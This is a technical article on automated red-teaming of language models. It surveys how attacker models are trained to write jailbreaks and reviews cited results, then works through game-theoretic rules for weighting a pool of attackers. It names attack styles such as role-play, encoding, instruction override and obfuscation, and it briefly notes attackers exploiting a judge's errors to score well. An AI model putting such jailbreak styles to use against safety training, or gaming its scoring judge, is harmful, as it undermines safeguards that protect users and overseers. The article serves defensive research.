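# Game Solvers for Weighting a Pool of Attackers in Language Model Red-Team Training

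## Training a defender against a pool of attackers

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find inputs that make it behave badly. The attacks usually target the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime. A *jailbreak* is a message worded so that the model complies anyway. In automated red-teaming, a second language model, the *attacker*, tries to write jailbreaks, and the developer then trains the first model, the *defender*, on the ones that work. Machines can do this at a scale that people cannot match, but OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* notes that automated attackers often repeat known strategies or come up with new ones that fail.

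Companies now use the method to build their main products. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs, and then used in training GPT-5.6. The paper's reason for using so much computing power is that collections of attacks from human testers or real misuse are small, and a defender trained on them quickly overfits to the patterns they contain.

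A developer with several attackers has to decide how often to use each one in training. The developer can follow a simple rule, such as using all of them equally often or only the newest, or can use methods from game theory to compute the frequencies from a table of how well each attacker does.

### The attacker, the judge and the attack success rate

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) describe the basic loop in *Active Attacks*. The attacker writes a prompt and the defender replies. A *judge*, in their case a classifier, takes both and returns the probability that the reply is harmful. That probability is the attacker's reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker to make high-scoring prompts more likely. They then fine-tune the defender on the attacker's collected prompts, each paired with a refusal.

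The standard measure of an attack is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts in which the judge finds the reply unsafe. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark, write it as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the defender's reply, $y$ is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants, and the judge $c$ returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

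The attack success rate depends a good deal on how it is measured. Mazeika and colleagues found that under older scoring methods, changing the length of the defender's replies could shift the rate by up to 30%. Many earlier judges also misjudged simple cases, such as a reply that opens with a refusal and then does what the attacker asked. Some researchers scored their attacks with the same judge they had optimised the attacks to satisfy, so an attack could score well by exploiting the judge's errors. Two success rates are comparable only if the judge and the reply length were the same for both.

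A defender can also reach an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request. To prevent this, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to the training and penalises the defender for refusing them. Attack success rates don't measure a defender's willingness to answer ordinary questions, so developers measure that separately.

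### What a defender learns from one attacker

Mazeika and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter defender against a single attack, GCG, which searches for strings of characters that make a model more likely to comply. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against this defender, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat, a strong model at the time. The training also helped against every other attack they tried, but it helped less against attacks that work differently from GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary prose. They concluded that training against several dissimilar attacks may be necessary.

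Yun and colleagues ran the fuller experiment, with every attacker against every defender. They trained attackers by four methods:

- REINFORCE, which simply maximises the judge's score.
- PPO + Novelty, which adds a bonus for prompts unlike earlier ones.
- GFlowNet, which aims to sample prompts in proportion to their reward instead of hunting for the best one.
- Active Attacks, their own method, which periodically retrains the defender on the attacks found so far and then restarts the attacker from scratch.

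They tuned a separate copy of the defender on each attacker's prompts, then attacked every copy with every attacker. The table below shows attack success rates (%), calculated as 100 minus the defence rate and averaged over four small open-weight models. It leaves out two weak attackers that even untuned models blocked about 98% of the time.

| Attacker | Untuned defender | Tuned on REINFORCE | Tuned on PPO + Novelty | Tuned on GFlowNet | Tuned on Active Attacks |
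|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 92.2 | 0.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| PPO + Novelty | 81.5 | 17.0 | 0.0 | 16.4 | 0.7 |
| GFlowNet | 96.6 | 37.2 | 39.2 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Active Attacks | 88.8 | 55.0 | 48.5 | 28.1 | 0.4 |

The defender tuned on REINFORCE blocks nearly all REINFORCE prompts, but more than half of the Active Attacks prompts still get through. It would have looked safe if tested only against the attacker it was trained with. Some of these averages come from runs that vary widely (the 17.0 has a standard deviation of 23 points), and the same kind of classifier both rewarded the attackers and scored the defenders. These limitations do not easily explain the large gaps in the bottom two rows.

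The defender in the last column, trained with Active Attacks, holds up against every attacker. Active Attacks restarts its attacker each round and pools the prompts from all the rounds, so this defender in effect trained against a series of attackers.

A milder version of the same failure appears when attacker and defender train together. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated the two in alternation. The success rate of attacks against the defender fell from 18.8% to 4.7% on HarmBench, but only from 39.3% to 24.0% on DAN, a set of jailbreaks that people wrote and shared online. The attacker had settled on a narrow set of framings, which Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues say "may explain" the weak result on DAN. This is a reasonable guess. A rival training method reached 10.3% on DAN from the same starting model, so the model was capable of better.

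Some defences are less sensitive to their training attacks. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes one that learns which of a model's attention heads to adjust, and how strongly. It rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, and 96.6% when trained on three families of attack. This is the best evidence here that variety in the training attacks can be unimportant for some kinds of defence, although an average can hide a single attack that works well. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) reports an intermediate case. Its defence kept the success rates of four unfamiliar jailbreak methods below 10%, but some pairings of training attacks generalised much better than others.

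### Why a lone attacker repeats itself

If a single attacker produced every kind of attack, there would be little need for a pool. In practice, attackers trained by reinforcement learning tend to narrow. Part of the reason is in the mathematics. Attacker training usually maximises the judge's score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for drifting away from ordinary language. Yun and colleagues give the exact solution of that problem:

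$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x)/\beta\big),$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the original language model and $r(x)$ is the average score that prompt $x$ earns. Take $\beta = 0.01$ and two prompts that the original model was equally likely to write, one scoring 0.9 and the other 0.8. The ideal attacker writes the first $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as often as the second. Both are dangerous, and a defender should see both, but the second all but vanishes.

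Search narrows the range of attacks further because an attacker learns only from the prompts it writes. It gets more practice with framings that already succeed and hardly any with rare ones. Yun and colleagues found that even attackers designed for variety kept to easy successes once they had found them. Their PPO + Novelty attacker wrote prompts that were varied by a standard measure of text similarity, but the examples printed in the paper all fall into one category of harm.

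In two experiments, attackers trained against a fixed defender concentrated on a few kinds of attack. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier attacker for which 54.7% of attacks were questions about stealing and 23.1% were questions about killing. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics and found that 86.3% of their attacker's attacks used the same one.

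Training the defender at the same time should help keep attacks varied, since a tactic stops working once the defender has learned to block it, but results are mixed. It helped when Liu and colleagues had one model play both roles against its current self, with no tactic exceeding 30% of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's range narrowed even though the defender was learning too, and Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, reproduced the effect in three runs. Tava represented the meaning of each attack numerically and measured how far apart an attacker's attempts at the same harmful request were. Over 24 updates, that spread shrank by 37 to 39%, while the share of first attempts that succeeded against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals made up none of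 the untrained attacker's successes and 63% of those late in training.

Tava's figures call for caution because the untrained attacker had only 20 successes and attacks grew longer during training. Comparing attacks of similar length shrinks the loss of spread to roughly 30%. Tava also decided when to stop after looking at interim results. The experiment had no comparison with a fixed defender, so it cannot show whether co-training slowed the narrowing or had no effect on it. Differences in set-up may explain the disagreement with Liu and colleagues. Their attacker rewrote 26,000 varied starting prompts and earned a reward for keeping each one's intent, while each of Tava's attackers worked from the same 96 harmful requests throughout.

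Training can also reward an attacker directly for variety. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker that receives many machine-written goals and gets a higher reward for attacks unlike its past attempts. The paper reports considerably more diverse attacks as a result. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports mixed results from a similar bonus. It improved variety and success on unfamiliar tasks in one case, but with some settings training collapsed for no clear reason. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's word choice random, but neither solved the problem, since an attacker can keep changing its wording while repeating one idea.

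### Attacker pools and style pools

The alternative is to stop asking one attacker for everything and to keep a pool. The word covers two different arrangements.

One kind of pool contains separately trained attacker models. Ma and colleagues build such a pool and treat each model as a stand-in for a human red-teamer with a particular background and way of working. Drawing an opponent means loading its model. Each model requires its own training run but doesn't change afterward, so its measured success against a given defender remains valid.

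The second arrangement uses one attacker model and a list of attack styles, and drawing an opponent means giving the model a different instruction. Tava's seven categories could serve as such a list: hypothetical framing, format transformation (such as asking for the content as a translation or a piece of code), instruction override, contextual manipulation, role play, obfuscation and claims of authority. Adding a style takes almost no work. But the styles all share one set of model weights, so training the attacker to be better at obfuscation may change how it role-plays, and every style then has to be measured again. The model may also drift from its instructions. Partly for this reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues score their attacker on whether it follows its assigned strategy. They suggest training with several such instructions to restore variety, though they did not try it.

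Tava gave the attacker no list of styles and left the choice to the model. The attacker used hypothetical framing 63% of the time and almost never claimed authority. These frequencies were still a kind of mixing weights, but they came from reward maximisation rather than being set by hand.

Wallace and colleagues instead train one versatile attacker against a varied pool of defenders, partly so that they do not need many specialised attackers. They expect an attacker that faces many defenders to learn to probe each one for its own weaknesses.

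### A payoff table and the game it describes

The table below illustrates the arithmetic with invented attack success rates, in percent, for three attackers against two defenders. Role-play asks the defender to adopt a persona, encoding disguises the request in another notation, and plain request asks directly. The developers trained D1 against role-play and D2 against encoding.

| Attacker | D1 | D2 |
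|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 10 | 50 |
| Encoding | 30 | 20 |
| Plain request | 5 | 8 |

A grid like this, with every attacker measured against every defender, is called a *payoff table*. It describes a *zero-sum game*, in which one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. A higher number is better for the attacker and worse for the defender.

Either side may use a *mixture*, which means drawing at random from its pool with fixed probabilities. On the attacker's side these probabilities are the *mixing weights* that a developer sets for training. A mixture on the defender's side means that a randomly drawn defender answers each conversation. If $p_i$ is the probability of attacker $i$, $q_j$ is the probability of defender $j$ and $M_{ij}$ is the entry in the table, the average attack success rate is

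$$V(p,q) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\, q_j\, M_{ij}.$$

*Uniform sampling* gives each attacker a weight of one third, so D1 averages $(10+30+5)/3 = 15$ and D2 averages $(50+20+8)/3 = 26$. D1 looks clearly better on this measure, but encoding still beats it 30% of the time, and a real attacker who discovers this has no reason to try anything else. Plain requests, the weakest attack against both defenders, also get a third of the weight, which mostly lowers the averages.

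Which defender is better depends on the weights. Suppose role-play appears 10% of the time, encoding 90%, and plain requests never. D1 now averages $0.1\times10+0.9\times30 = 28$ and D2 averages $0.1\times50+0.9\times20 = 23$, so D2 is better.

A *best response* is whatever does best against a given opponent or mixture. For a defender facing the weights $p$, it is the column with the lowest average:

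$$\text{BR}(p) = \arg\min_j \sum_i p_i M_{ij}.$$

D1 is the best response to uniform weights, and D2 is the best response to the 10/90 mixture. If each side responds only to the other's latest move, their choices cycle. The best attack on D1 is encoding, the best defender against encoding is D2, the best attack on D2 is role-play, and the best defender against role-play is D1. No pair of one attacker and one defender is stable, because one side always gains by switching.

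Mixtures can settle. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of mixtures $(p^*, q^*)$ from which neither side gains by changing alone:

$$V(p, q^*) \;\le\; V(p^*, q^*) \;\le\; V(p^*, q) \quad \text{for every } p \text{ and } q.$$

The left-hand inequality means that no other attack mixture does better against $q^*$, and the right-hand one means that no other defence does better against $p^*$. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite zero-sum game has such a pair. *Exploitability* measures how far a pair is from equilibrium by adding up what each side could gain by switching to its best response. When the attackers are weighted uniformly and the defender plays D1, the attackers could gain 15 points (from 15 to 30) by moving entirely to encoding and the defender could gain nothing, so exploitability is 15.

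All of this concerns a *restricted game*, in which each side can use only what is already in its pool. The full game includes every message anyone could type and every defender anyone could train. An equilibrium of the three-by-two table guarantees nothing about a fourth style of attack, and exploitability can be zero within the table but large in the full game.

The weights that rank D1 and D2 also determine how often the next defender, D3, trains against each attacker. If D3 trains on too little encoding, it may inherit D1's weakness, and if it trains on too little role-play, it may inherit D2's. One option is to sample the three attackers uniformly. Another is to use the equilibrium of the table, which gives them different weights.

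## Rules for setting the mixing weights

A *meta-solver* is a rule that takes a payoff table and returns mixing weights. The simplest rules ignore the numbers in the table. Others treat the table as a game and solve it, either exactly or by many small adjustments. Different rules can produce very different weights. On the invented table in the previous section, one of the rules below gives role-play a tenth of the training and another gives it two thirds.

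Written as a matrix, that table is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 50 \\ 30 & 20 \\ 5 & 8 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rows for role-play, encoding and plain request, and columns for the defenders D1 and D2. As before, $p_i$ is the weight on attacker $i$ and $q_j$ the weight on defender $j$.

### Uniform sampling

With $n$ attackers in the pool, uniform sampling sets

$$p_i = \frac{1}{n} \quad \text{for every } i.$$

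The developer can use this rule without measuring anything, and errors in the table can't affect it. *PoolFlip* (Cadet, Boboila and colleagues, 2025), a study of automated defenders in a computer-security game, describes it as a common meta-solver.

Uniform weights also give a modest guarantee. Success rates cannot be negative, so in a pool of $n$ attackers, no attacker's rate can exceed $n$ times the average. D1 averages 15% under uniform weights against three attackers, so none of them succeeds more than 45% of the time (the true worst case is 30%). The guarantee weakens as the pool grows. With twenty attackers, one could succeed every time even if the average were only 5%.

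Latest-opponent training is simpler still. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), which introduced policy-space response oracles, describes it as giving the newest opponent a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. This rule has no guarantee on this table, where best responses to the latest opponent cycle.

### Nash weights by linear programming

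The attackers' half of a Nash equilibrium is the mixture with the highest success rate against whichever defender handles it best. Call that worst-case rate $v$. Finding it is a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise } \; & v \\
\text{subject to } \; & 10p_1 + 30p_2 + 5p_3 \ge v \quad \text{(against D1)} \\
& 50p_1 + 20p_2 + 8p_3 \ge v \quad \text{(against D2)} \\
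& p_1 + p_2 + p_3 = 1, \quad p_1, p_2, p_3 \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Plain requests drop out at once. Role-play succeeds more often than they do against both defenders, so moving weight from plain requests to role-play always helps the attackers. That leaves role-play with some weight $p$ and encoding with $1-p$. D1 then averages $30 - 20p$ and D2 averages $20 + 30p$. As $p$ rises the first falls and the second climbs, so the lower of the two is highest where they meet:

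$$30 - 20p = 20 + 30p \;\Rightarrow\; p = 0.2, \quad v = 26.$$

The attackers' weights are therefore 0.2, 0.8 and 0. The defenders' mixture is the one that keeps the best attack's success rate as low as possible. If $q$ is the weight on D1, role-play succeeds $50 - 40q$ percent of the time and encoding $20 + 10q$ percent. These rates are equal at $q = 0.6$, where both are 26% and plain requests succeed only 6.2% of the time. The defenders' weights are therefore 0.6 and 0.4.

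The weights must leave the defenders with no reason to prefer D1 or D2. Switching from D2 to D1 cuts role-play's success by 40 points and raises encoding's by only 10, so encoding needs four times as much weight as role-play, even though role-play has the highest number in the table.

These attack weights earn at least 26% against D1, D2 or any mixture of them. No other weights can guarantee more, because the 0.6/0.4 mixture of defenders holds every attacker in the pool to at most 26%. Encoding would earn 30% against D1 alone, and role-play would earn 50% against D2 alone. In 1956 Dantzig adapted the simplex method, a general procedure for linear programs, to construct optimal mixtures for both players, and modern software solves a table with hundreds of rows almost instantly.

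In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) proposed Nash weights for scoring AI systems against each other and against benchmark tasks. They proved that when the results form a strict ranking, the top policy gets all the weight. When the results are purely cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, uniform weights are an equilibrium. Most tables of results fall between these extremes, and Balduzzi and colleagues note that no general formula describes the weights in those cases.

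For training, the main weakness of Nash weights is that they give no weight to most of the pool. The simplex method gives weight to at most as many attackers as there are defenders in the table. A developer with fifty attack styles and two defenders would train on at most two of the styles, and with one defender would train only on the style that currently beats it most often. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) makes a similar criticism of Nash weighting in benchmarks, where systems may be scored on a handful of tasks even though plenty of data exists on the others. It adds that the method has no way to mark a task as important, which is also a problem for a developer who cares most about one kind of misuse.

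Zero weight may be harmless when the next defender already blocks an attack and keeps doing so. But with weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0, D3's training would include no plain harmful requests, and the weight calculation would not prevent D3 from getting worse at refusing them. Balduzzi and colleagues favour Nash weights for evaluation, but they call the method "a harsh master" and doubt that it is the best way to build a training curriculum.

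### Fictitious play

George W. Brown suggested a way to approach an equilibrium without solving a linear program. Two players play the game over and over in their heads. In each round, each picks the best response to the opponent's average behaviour so far. If $\bar p^{\,t}$ and $\bar q^{\,t}$ are the average weights after $t$ rounds, the next choices are

$$i_{t+1} \in \arg\max_i \sum_j M_{ij}\,\bar q^{\,t}_j, \qquad j_{t+1} \in \arg\min_j \sum_i \bar p^{\,t}_i M_{ij},$$

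and the attackers' average moves a little towards the latest choice:

$$\bar p^{\,t+1} = \bar p^{\,t} + \frac{1}{t+1}\big(e_{i_{t+1}} - \bar p^{\,t}\big),$$

where $e_i$ is the set of weights with everything on attacker $i$. The defenders' average moves in the same way. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that in every finite zero-sum game the worst-case results of the two averages converge to the value of the game.

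Suppose the first round on the invented table is role-play against D1. Encoding is the best attack on D1, and D1 is the best defence against role-play, so the second round is encoding against D1. The next three rounds are the same, because the record still contains enough role-play for D1 to be the best defence. After five rounds the attackers have used role-play once and encoding four times, so their average is exactly 0.2 role-play and 0.8 encoding.

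The attackers keep choosing encoding past this point because the defenders have used only D1, against which encoding is still the best attack. D1 and D2 tie in round 6, and the defenders switch to D2 in round 7. The attackers don't return to role-play until round 11, when its share has fallen to 0.1. They then use it for too long, and its share reaches 0.44 in round 16. The table below shows the run, with every tie going to the policy listed first.

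| Rounds played | Role-play's share of attacks | D1's share of defences | Lowest rate the attack average earns (%) | Highest rate the defence average concedes (%) | Exploitability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 21.3 | 26.3 | 5.0 |
| 35 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 26.0 | 28.3 | 2.3 |
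| 50 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 1.8 |

Exploitability falls over the long run but not in every round, and the two sides reach their equilibrium weights at different times. Robinson noted that the value of the game always lies between the minimum guaranteed by the attackers' average from any one round and the maximum allowed by the defenders' average from any other. Here the attackers' average from round 5 guarantees at least 26%, and the defenders' average from round 10 allows at most 26%. A developer who keeps the best average for each side therefore has the exact equilibrium after ten rounds. Robinson warned that the two bounds do not always meet.

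Robinson also described a version in which the players take turns, so that one of them responds to a record that already includes the other's newest move. This version seemed to converge faster in her numerical examples. Berger found in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's 1951 process also differs from the modern textbook one in the order in which the players update their beliefs.

After more than seventy years of study, mathematicians still do not fully understand how fast fictitious play converges. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) explains that the classical proofs imply that the distance from equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/(m+n-2)}$ in a table with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. Under that bound, halving the distance can take up to eight times as many rounds in the three-by-two table and about 262,000 times as many in a ten-by-ten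 table. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a much faster rate, $t^{-1/2}$, at which four times as many rounds would be enough whatever the table's size.

Karlin's conjecture is false. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found slow convergence in a very simple game, but only by breaking ties in the least helpful way. *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019) showed that the conjecture holds for tables with zeros everywhere off the diagonal, provided that ties follow a fixed rule. Wang's counterexample is a ten-by-ten game with no ties after the first step, in which the distance shrinks no faster than $t^{-1/3}$. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2026) shows that the 1/3 can be replaced by any positive number, however small, again without ties. Some variants converge faster.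 *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) reports a rate of $1/t$ for a version in continuous time.

This matters little to a developer who already has a complete table, because linear programming gives the answer directly. Fictitious play is more useful when the table is incomplete and the developer can only train a best response.

Fictitious play is equivalent to uniform sampling if the developer adds each round's best response to the pool, even when it copies an attacker already there. After five rounds of the run above, the pool holds one role-play attacker and four encoding attackers, so uniform sampling gives role-play a total weight of 0.2 and encoding 0.8. Lanctot and colleagues define fictitious play this way, as equal weights on all the earlier policies. If the developer deleted the copies, uniform sampling would give role-play and encoding a weight of 0.5 each.

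### Replicator dynamics

Taylor and Jonker (1978) studied populations of animals that compete by playing a game, in which strategies with above-average results become more common. Biologists and game theorists now call such equations *replicator dynamics*. For attackers and defenders the equations are

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\Big[\sum_j M_{ij}q_j - V(p,q)\Big], \qquad \frac{dq_j}{dt} = q_j\Big[V(p,q) - \sum_i p_i M_{ij}\Big],$$

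where $V(p,q)$ is the average attack success rate. An attacker gains weight when it succeeds more often than the attackers do on average. A defender gains weight when it concedes less than the defenders do on average.

To compute one step, start from equal weights on both sides, write the success rates as fractions and use a step size of 1. Role-play succeeds at a rate of 0.30 against the even mixture of defenders, encoding at 0.25 and plain requests at 0.065, for an average of 0.205. The new attack weights are

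$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{role-play:} \quad & \tfrac13 + \tfrac13(0.30 - 0.205) = 0.365, \\
\text{encoding:} \quad & \tfrac13 + \tfrac13(0.25 - 0.205) = 0.348, \\
\text{plain request:} \quad & \tfrac13 + \tfrac13(0.065 - 0.205) = 0.287.
\end{aligned}
$$

On the other side, D1 concedes 0.15 and D2 concedes 0.26, so D1 rises from 0.5 to 0.5275.

The weight on plain requests keeps falling towards zero from here. Role-play gains the most in this step, even though its equilibrium weight is only 0.2, because D2 is still common. Role-play is a better attack than encoding when D1 has less than 60% of the defence, and encoding is better when D1 has more. D1 is the better defender when role-play makes up more than 20% of attacks, and D2 is better below that share.

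These four conditions produce a loop. Plenty of role-play makes D1 grow. Once D1 passes 60%, role-play shrinks. When role-play drops below 20%, D2 starts to recover, and once D1 is back under 60%, role-play grows again. Nothing in the equations pulls the weights inward. With plain requests gone, write $x$ for the share of role-play and $y$ for the share of D1. The quantity

$$x^{0.2}(1-x)^{0.8}\,y^{0.6}(1-y)^{0.4}$$

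then stays constant for ever. It is largest at the equilibrium, so a run that starts anywhere else can never reach it. If $x$ and $y$ both start at one half, role-play swings between about 3% and 52% of attacks, and D1 between about 29% and 86% of the defence.

The average over a loop does settle, and the proof is short. With success rates as fractions, the equations give

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x}{1-x} = 0.3 - 0.5\,y, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = 0.5\,x - 0.1.$$

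After one full loop $x$ is back where it began, so the left-hand side of the first equation adds up to zero. The right-hand side must too, so the average of $y$ must be 0.6. By the same argument, the second equation makes the average of $x$ equal to 0.2. A developer should therefore use weights averaged over a long run, because the weights when the program stops could be almost anywhere on the loop.

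A computer can only approximate the curve in finite steps, and each step carries the weights slightly too far. Taylor and Jonker found the same problem in biology. They showed that, under a mild condition, an evolutionarily stable state is always stable when change is continuous, but overshoot can make it unstable when change comes in discrete generations. In a zero-sum game like this one, plain finite steps make the weights spiral slowly outward, so the step size has to be small.

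Another limitation is that an attacker with a weight of zero stays at zero, however well it would do, because of the factor $p_i$ at the front of the equation. Every attacker added to the pool therefore needs a positive starting weight.

### Projected replicator dynamics

Lanctot and colleagues wanted to train policies that work well against many opponents, and they saw a problem with Nash weights: a policy trained on them never meets situations that no equilibrium opponent creates. Their remedy, *projected replicator dynamics*, sets a floor under every weight. With $n$ policies in a pool and a setting $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, no weight may fall below $\gamma/n$. Each update takes an ordinary replicator step and then, if any weight is too low, moves to the nearest set of weights that respects the floor:

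$$p \leftarrow P\Big(p + \delta\,\frac{dp}{dt}\Big), \qquad P(z) = \arg\min_{p'} \lVert p' - z \rVert \quad \text{over } p' \text{ with } p'_i \ge \frac{\gamma}{n},\ \sum_i p'_i = 1.$$

Lanctot and colleagues found that $\gamma = 0.4$ worked best when they measured exploitability in a small poker game. With three attackers, this value gives a floor of 0.4/3, or about 0.133. If a replicator step produces weights of 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the projection raises the third to 0.133 and subtracts the difference equally from the other two, which gives 0.258, 0.608 and 0.133.

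The floor changes the equilibrium as well as the path the weights take towards it. If no attacker's weight may fall below 0.133, the equilibrium of the invented table moves from 0.2, 0.8 and 0 to about 0.165, 0.701 and 0.133. The attackers' guaranteed success rate drops from 26% to 23.4% because they must now use plain requests for some of their attempts. The weights can still circle above the floor, so averaging them is still sensible.

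In return, the floor restores some of the protection of uniform sampling. If a defender's average is 5% under weights with this floor, no attacker in the pool can succeed more than 37.5% of the time. Under the Nash weights, a defender could give in to every plain request without changing its average. The drawback is that the developer has to choose $\gamma$, and the payoff table does not determine the right value. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 gives replicator dynamics, and setting it to 1 gives uniform sampling.

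### Softmax weighting and regret matching

Many developers would simply train more on whatever attack currently works best. *Softmax weighting* is a smooth version of this. If $s_i$ is attacker $i$'s success rate against the current defender, the weights are

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(s_k/\tau)}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the rule favours the strongest attacks. A very high temperature gives nearly uniform weights, and a very low one puts nearly all the weight on the strongest attack. At a temperature of 10 percentage points, the weights against D1 are 0.11 for role-play, 0.82 for encoding and 0.07 for plain requests, which happen to be fairly close to the equilibrium. Against D2 they are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01.

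That swing is the method's weakness, because a defender trained after D2 would train almost entirely on role-play attacks and might lose its resistance to encoding attacks. Softmax weights based on one defender have no convergence guarantee, and at low temperatures they lead to the same cycling as latest-opponent training.

*Hedge* avoids this by adding up each attacker's results over all the rounds so far. Lanctot and colleagues use it as one of their meta-solvers. If $S_i^t$ is the total that attacker $i$ would have earned against the defender mixtures of the first $t$ rounds, the next weights are

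$$p_i^{t+1} = \frac{\exp(\eta S_i^t)}{\sum_k \exp(\eta S_k^t)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. The defenders do the same with the opposite sign. With small steps, Hedge follows nearly the same path as replicator dynamics, so its current weights can also circle while their average approaches equilibrium.

The guarantee for the average rests on *regret*, the amount by which a side would have done better by using its single best policy in every round. For the attackers, the average regret after $T$ rounds is the best success rate any attacker has against $\bar q$, minus the average success rate over the run. For the defenders, it is the average success rate over the run minus the lowest rate any defender concedes to $\bar p$. The two add up to

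$$\max_i \sum_j M_{ij}\bar q_j \;-\; \min_j \sum_i \bar p_i M_{ij},$$

which is the exploitability of the averages. Any rule that drives both regrets to zero therefore finds an equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

With success rates as fractions and a suitable $\eta$, Hedge keeps the average regret of a side with $n$ policies below $\sqrt{\ln n/(2T)}$. After 10,000 rounds, exploitability is guaranteed to be at most 1.3 percentage points on the invented table, and at most about 3 points on a table with a hundred policies on each side. These rounds take very little computing time because they only involve arithmetic on a finished table. Adding policies to the pool loosens this bound far less than it loosens the classical bound for fictitious play.

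Lanctot and colleagues also test *regret matching*, which needs no temperature. It adds up each policy's regret over the rounds, sets negative totals to zero and makes the weights proportional to the results. Starting from equal weights on the invented table, role-play has a regret of $30 - 20.5 = 9.5$ points, encoding 4.5 and plain requests $-14$. The next weights are $9.5/14 = 0.68$, $4.5/14 = 0.32$ and 0. The first step overshoots badly, but in zero-sum games the weights averaged over many rounds converge to an equilibrium. Lanctot and colleagues mix some uniform sampling into both Hedge and regret matching, for the same reason that they set a minimum weight in replicator dynamics.

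Researchers are still inventing such rules and have begun to automate part of the work. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the code of meta-solvers and kept the versions that lowered exploitability in four small games. They let the search use different rules to set the weights for training and for evaluation. A red-team developer could likewise train on weights with a floor but judge the resulting pool by its Nash equilibrium.

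### Duplicate attackers

Pools of attackers easily accumulate near-copies. Two training runs may converge on the same trick, or a list of styles may include three kinds of role-play that differ only in the persona. Suppose the developer adds two exact copies of role-play to the invented table, for a pool of five. Uniform sampling now draws role-play three times out of five instead of one time in three. D1's average falls from 15% to 13%, and D2's rises from 26% to 35.6%. D1 looks better, though it is still just as weak against encoding.

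Copies can also reverse a ranking. Replacing the role-play copies with four extra copies of encoding puts D2 ahead, with an average of 22.6% to D1's 23.6%. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example with three AI systems and three tasks, in which adding a slight variant of one task makes the best and worst systems on average trade places.

Nash weights do not have this problem. A mixture that uses role-play 20% of the time has the same expected payoff whichever copy it uses, so the total weight stays at 0.2. Balduzzi and colleagues prove more generally that if a copied policy had weight $w$ in an equilibrium, any division of $w$ among the copies gives an equilibrium of the larger table, and adding the copies' weights back together gives an equilibrium of the original table.

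The rules between uniform and Nash are only partly protected against copies. The table below shows the total weight on role-play under each rule, before and after the two copies are added. The softmax row uses success rates against D1 and a temperature of 10 points. The floor row gives the equilibrium when $\gamma = 0.4$.

| Rule | One role-play attacker | Three identical role-play attackers |
|---|---|---|
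| Uniform sampling | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Softmax | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Equilibrium with a floor | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The floor applies to each policy separately, so copies of an attacker can push its total weight too high. With five attackers the floor is 0.08, so three copies of role-play must together receive at least 0.24, which is more than the Nash weight. A developer who wants a floor would do better to group similar attackers first and apply the floor to each group.

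Near-copies cause a different problem for Nash weights. If a variant of role-play beats D2 51% of the time instead of 50%, the equilibrium gives the variant a weight of about 0.196 and the original zero. Their combined weight barely changes, but a one-point difference, which could easily be measurement error, determines which of the two the next defender trains on.

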